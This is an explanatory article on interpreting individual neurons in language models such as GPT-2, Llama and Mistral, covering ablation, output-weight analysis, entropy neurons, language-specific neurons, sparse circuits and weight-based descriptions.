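If a model's loss on French text were 3.0, a rise of 8% would lower its typical probability for the correct token from 5.0% to 3.9%. A rise of 0.2% would lower it by 0.03 percentage points. The larger model has about 43 times as many neurons (524,000 compared with 12,000), and the effect was 40 times smaller, roughly as we would expect if the larger model spread the same work over more neurons. Two models aren't enough to establish a trend, though.

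The lack of effect on other text adds little to what the activations had shown. A neuron that is inactive on English already has an activation near zero there, so fixing it at zero can't change much. The rise on French text is new information, but the main results don't include random neurons to show how unusual it is. An 8% rise from one neuron in 12,000 does seem large, but the 0.2% is hard to interpret without a comparison.

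Gurnee and colleagues also caution that proving a neuron responds to only one thing is extremely difficult. Many of their code neurons were inactive inside comments, and the French neuron activated on French names in other text.

### Why a small effect can hide a real role

Several neurons may do the same job, so removing one makes little difference. Suppose five neurons each add 1 to a French signal, and a later layer treats the text as French if the signal is at least 3. Removing any one neuron leaves a signal of 4, so the later layer still treats the text as French, but removing three leaves 2, which is too low. An analyst who ablated the neurons one at a time would wrongly conclude that the model uses none of them.

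Gurnee and colleagues suggest that GPT-2's universal neurons may include near-duplicates because several neurons compute the same property with partly independent errors, and together give a better estimate than any one of them. Very few of the neurons had nearly identical weights, which fits this explanation better than literal copying. Gurnee and colleagues also note that a model can get the same information in several ways, as the previous-token neurons illustrate, and that this complicates ablation studies.

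Averaging can hide an effect too. If removing a neuron raises the loss by 20% on 1% of French tokens and not at all on the rest, the average rise is about 0.2%. Comparing the loss token by token can reveal such an effect, and tokens such as "return", whose continuation depends on the context, are a good place to start.

Ablating suspected duplicate neurons together is the best way to deal with redundancy. The baseline should then be the effect of ablating random groups of the same size, since removing enough neurons will damage any model.

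### Reading the output weights

The second check needs only the weights. In its last step, the model multiplies the residual stream by a matrix W_U, which has one row for each token in the vocabulary, to get the scores of all possible next tokens. Multiplying a neuron's output vector by the same matrix gives its approximate direct effect on each score:

direct effect ≈ activation × W_U w_out

A gated neuron with a negative activation suppresses the tokens at the top of this list. The approximation leaves out the final rescaling step and anything later layers do with the neuron's output.

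In GPT-2, Gurnee and colleagues found three common patterns in these lists.

| Kind of neuron | Effect on the next token | Example | Distribution of effects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prediction | Raises the scores of a small, related set | Years from 1700 to 2050 | High kurtosis, positive skew |
| Suppression | Lowers the scores of a small, related set | Tokens that contain an opening bracket | High kurtosis, negative skew |
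| Partition | Raises one large group and lowers another | Tokens with a space in front, against those without | High variance |

Prediction neurons became more common from about the middle of the network onwards, but at the very end there was a sudden shift towards suppression neurons. The pattern was nearly the same in all five GPT-2 models, and similar in Pythia.

A neuron's activations can be badly misleading about its function. For example, some suppression neurons make the model less likely to predict a year, yet they activate far more often when the next token is a year. Someone reading their top examples would find passages leading up to dates such as "1970" and might wrongly conclude that the neurons help to predict years. Gurnee and colleagues suggest that these neurons activate when a year is plausible but not certain, and that they work with prediction neurons to give a better-calibrated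 estimate.

Output weights can also refine a roughly correct description. In the Pythia study, Gurnee and colleagues looked at neurons that activate on punctuation at the end of a sentence. As expected, these neurons raise the scores of most capitalised tokens and lower those of most lower-case ones. But the lower-case tokens they raise most include "amazon" and "wordpress", so the neurons probably also help the model write web addresses, in which a full stop doesn't end a sentence.

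### Entropy neurons

Some neurons have an effect that doesn't show in their top examples or promoted tokens. Neuron 945 in the last layer of GPT-2 Medium has some of the largest weights in the model, yet it has a smaller direct effect on the scores than any other neuron. This is odd, because training penalises large weights and a neuron in the last layer can only influence the scores.

Gurnee and colleagues propose that the neuron acts through the final rescaling step, which divides the residual stream by its standard deviation. The neuron adds a large vector in a direction that W_U maps to nearly zero. This raises the standard deviation, so the division shrinks everything else, including the parts that determine the scores. For example, if three tokens have scores of 4, 2 and 0, their probabilities are about 87%, 12% and 2%. If the standard deviation doubles, the scores become 2, 1 and 0,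 and the probabilities become about 67%, 24% and 9%. The ranking stays the same, but the model is less confident. The team calls this an entropy neuron because it spreads the probabilities more evenly.

To test the idea, they fixed the neuron at a range of activations and did the same with 20 random neurons from the last two layers. Higher activations of the entropy neuron greatly increased the divisor and the entropy, but left the rank of the correct token mostly unchanged. The stable ranking is stronger evidence than the larger divisor, because any neuron with very large weights would probably increase the divisor, and they had excluded such neurons from the random group. They also found a neuron one layer earlier whose output vector points in almost the opposite direction, and raising its activation made the model more confident.

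The experiment shows what the neuron does at activations the researchers chose. They acknowledge that this doesn't prove the model uses the neuron as a general control on confidence. In some cases, a higher activation lowered the entropy instead of raising it.

Other neurons act through attention. Attention heads, the units that bring in information from earlier positions, often attend almost entirely to the beginning-of-text marker, from which they usually copy very little. Neuron 3594 in layer 4 of GPT-2 Medium makes one head in the next layer attend more to the marker, which reduces the head's output. A list of the tokens the neuron promotes would not show this effect. Removing the neuron's contribution to that head made the head attend less to the marker and increased its output.

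### Do language neurons improve performance in that language?

If the neurons that activate mainly on Hindi are important for processing it, controlling them might improve a model's performance in Hindi. Mondal, Sen and colleagues (2025) tested this on Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral Nemo 12B in *Language-specific Neurons Do Not Facilitate Cross-Lingual Transfer*. One of their two selection methods was the entropy method, which selects neurons whose activity is concentrated in a few languages.

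The researchers trained the models on a task in English and tested them in another language while fixing that language's neurons at a constant, such as zero or their average activation on Wikipedia text in that language. In one task, the model had to decide whether a sentence followed from another, contradicted it or did neither. Fixing the neurons selected by entropy at their average changed accuracy by at most one percentage point in five of six cases and lowered it by 6.3 points in the sixth.

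The second task was question answering. The table shows the percentage of answers that exactly matched the correct one, again for neurons selected by the entropy method.

| Model and language | No change | Neurons fixed at their average | Neurons fixed at zero |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, Vietnamese | 41 | 40 | 32 |
| Llama, Hindi | 38 | 40 | 23 |
| Llama, Chinese | 56 | 10 | 33 |
| Mistral, Vietnamese | 39 | 42 | 13 |
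| Mistral, Hindi | 38 | 35 | 22 |
| Mistral, Chinese | 47 | 24 | 14 |

Fixing the neurons at their average improved performance slightly in two cases and reduced it severely in Chinese. Mondal and colleagues conclude that zeroing the neurons does not significantly reduce task performance. This holds for the first task, where scores fell by at most 1.5 points, but not for question answering, where they fell by 9 to 33 points.

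Their conclusion fits the neurons from their other selection method better, since zeroing those neurons changed five of the six question-answering scores by one point or less. But it isn't clear that this method finds language neurons, because its printed formula compares each neuron's activation with that neuron's own 90th percentile in the same language, which every neuron exceeds about 10% of the time.

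Training the selected neurons further didn't help either, and training random neurons gave similar results. This may be because the training data was in English, on which Hindi neurons are rarely active, so they would have received little training signal. The team also trained the attention layers, which may have been enough to learn the task.

The activation statistics still hold after these experiments. A neuron that is active on 60% of Hindi tokens and 1% of English ones has those rates whatever happens when someone fixes it at a constant. The zeroing results suggest that the model uses these neurons, and zeroing also made it worse at predicting ordinary text. But activation statistics can't show that a neuron limits the model's Hindi, or that holding it at a typical Hindi value would help. Fixing a neuron at a constant also removes its variation from token to token, which may carry other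 information. Mondal and colleagues suggest that the neurons are polysemantic and contribute to the task as well as to the language.

### Circuits of individual neurons

Testing neurons in groups can reveal more than testing them one at a time. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, looked for circuits, small sets of connected neurons that together account for a behaviour. They scored each neuron by multiplying its activation, or the difference in its activation between two contrasting sentences, by an estimate of how strongly the output depends on it. They kept the neurons with the highest scores, fixed all others at their mean, and calculated

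faithfulness = (result with the circuit alone − result with no neurons) / (result with the full model − result with no neurons)

where "no neurons" means that every neuron is at its mean. One test behaviour was subject–verb agreement, with the result being how much higher the model scored "are" than "is" after "The parents", for example. If the full model preferred "are" by 5 points, the circuit alone by 4.8 and the model with no neurons by 0, faithfulness would be 0.96. They also ablated the circuit and kept everything else, to check that the preference disappeared. This guards against redundancy, because duplicates outside the circuit would keep the preference alive.

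In Llama 3.1 8B, about 200 feed-forward neurons (fewer than one in 2,000) were enough for nearly perfect results on both tests. The circuits were about as small as those built from sparse autoencoder features. But the test sentences followed a few fixed templates, so agreement in natural text may require more neurons.

The team then traced how the chat version of the model answers a question about the capital of the state containing Dallas. They found 257 neurons with high scores and picked out 23 whose descriptions, taken from Choi and colleagues, were especially meaningful. These formed six groups, including Dallas, Texas, "say a capital" and "say Austin". Each label includes the sign of the activation. For example, neuron 8079 in layer 23 matters when its activation is negative, which its description links to the word "is" in statements about state capitals.

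Multiplying a group's activations by a chosen factor changed the model's top answer for five of the six groups. Suppressing the Texas group made the model name the capitals of other states. For most of 50 similar questions, adjusting neuron 8079 alone could switch the top answer from the capital to the state.

This is much better evidence of function than a description alone, but the researchers' choices favour a clear explanation. They selected 23 neurons partly because their descriptions made sense, and they chose a suitable factor between −4 and 4 for each group. The other 234 neurons also had high scores, so a full account of the answer would have to explain them too.

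### Descriptions based on weights

Output weights could also help to describe a neuron if they reveal part of its function. Gur-Arieh and colleagues had a language model write descriptions from the tokens that a neuron most promotes and suppresses. Their second method raised the neuron's activation on 32 short passages and listed the tokens whose scores changed most. They compared both methods with descriptions based on top-activating examples, using 2,560 neurons from Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct.

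To test how well a description captured the neuron's input, a model wrote five sentences that fitted it and five that didn't. A description passed if the fitting sentences activated the neuron more on average, which would happen about half the time by chance.

| Basis of the description | Passed the input test |
|---|---|
| Top-activating examples | 85.6% |
| Top-activating examples, best of many candidates (Choi and colleagues) | 89.8% |
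| Tokens whose scores change when the neuron's activation rises | 74% |
| Tokens promoted and suppressed by the output weights | 71.2% |

For the output test, the team raised the neuron's activation while the model wrote text, and did the same with two other neurons. Another model then had to pick the set of texts that matched the description. Output-based descriptions generally did better on this test, both for neurons and for sparse autoencoder features. Combining the two sources usually gave the best results overall.

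Output weights can also suggest text to try on a unit that never activates in a corpus. Gur-Arieh and colleagues did this for apparently dead autoencoder features in Gemma-2-2B. Their prompts activated 62% of the residual stream features but only 9% of the feed-forward layer features. Most of the successful prompts were the beginning-of-text marker and one other token, so some of these features might still never activate on ordinary text.

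A single list of tokens can be confusing if a neuron does several things. *Disentangling MLP Neuron Weights in Vocabulary Space* addresses this by splitting the neuron's weights. Its method searches near a neuron's weight vector for a direction that strongly affects only a small set of tokens, using high kurtosis as the criterion. It then sets those tokens aside and searches again, up to 50 times. The method works on both input and output weights and requires no text.

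In a test with newly written sentences, 46% to 71% of the parts it found in the input weights had a description that correctly predicted higher activations, depending on the model and layer. The share was 33% to 49% for parts derived from sparse autoencoders and 17% to 25% for the random baseline.

The paper then combines the parts into full descriptions for 150 Llama neurons. A judge model was given a passage that activated the neuron and chose between two descriptions. On passages ranked 100th to 500th by activation, it chose the new descriptions over those of Choi and colleagues in 63% to 69% of comparisons. The new descriptions also did better in this range than descriptions based on both top examples and promoted tokens, but the two were nearly tied on the top 100 passages from the Pile. This fits the idea that descriptions based on top examples are weakest at moderate activations.

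Splitting the weights requires no corpus, but the model that described each part also received top-activating examples from 2 million tokens of the Pile, so the descriptions are not based on the weights alone. The judge received only passages that activated the neuron, so it could not penalise descriptions for being too broad. This may favour descriptions assembled from dozens of parts.

### What weights can and cannot replace

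A neuron's weights are most useful for identifying which tokens it directly promotes, especially in later layers. The resulting list of tokens doesn't depend on a corpus. Weights can also suggest responses too rare to appear in a sample of text.

A neuron's weights alone can't show how often it is active, because this also depends on the text. The Go neuron would be active far more often on GitHub than on Wikipedia, with the same weights. Precision also depends on the text, as does whether a direction that looks meaningful in the weights ever occurs strongly in practice. Gur-Arieh and colleagues also note that vocabulary-based methods may work poorly for properties that are hard to express in words, such as position. An analyst still needs recorded activations for all of these, and an intervention to find out how much the model depends on the neuron.
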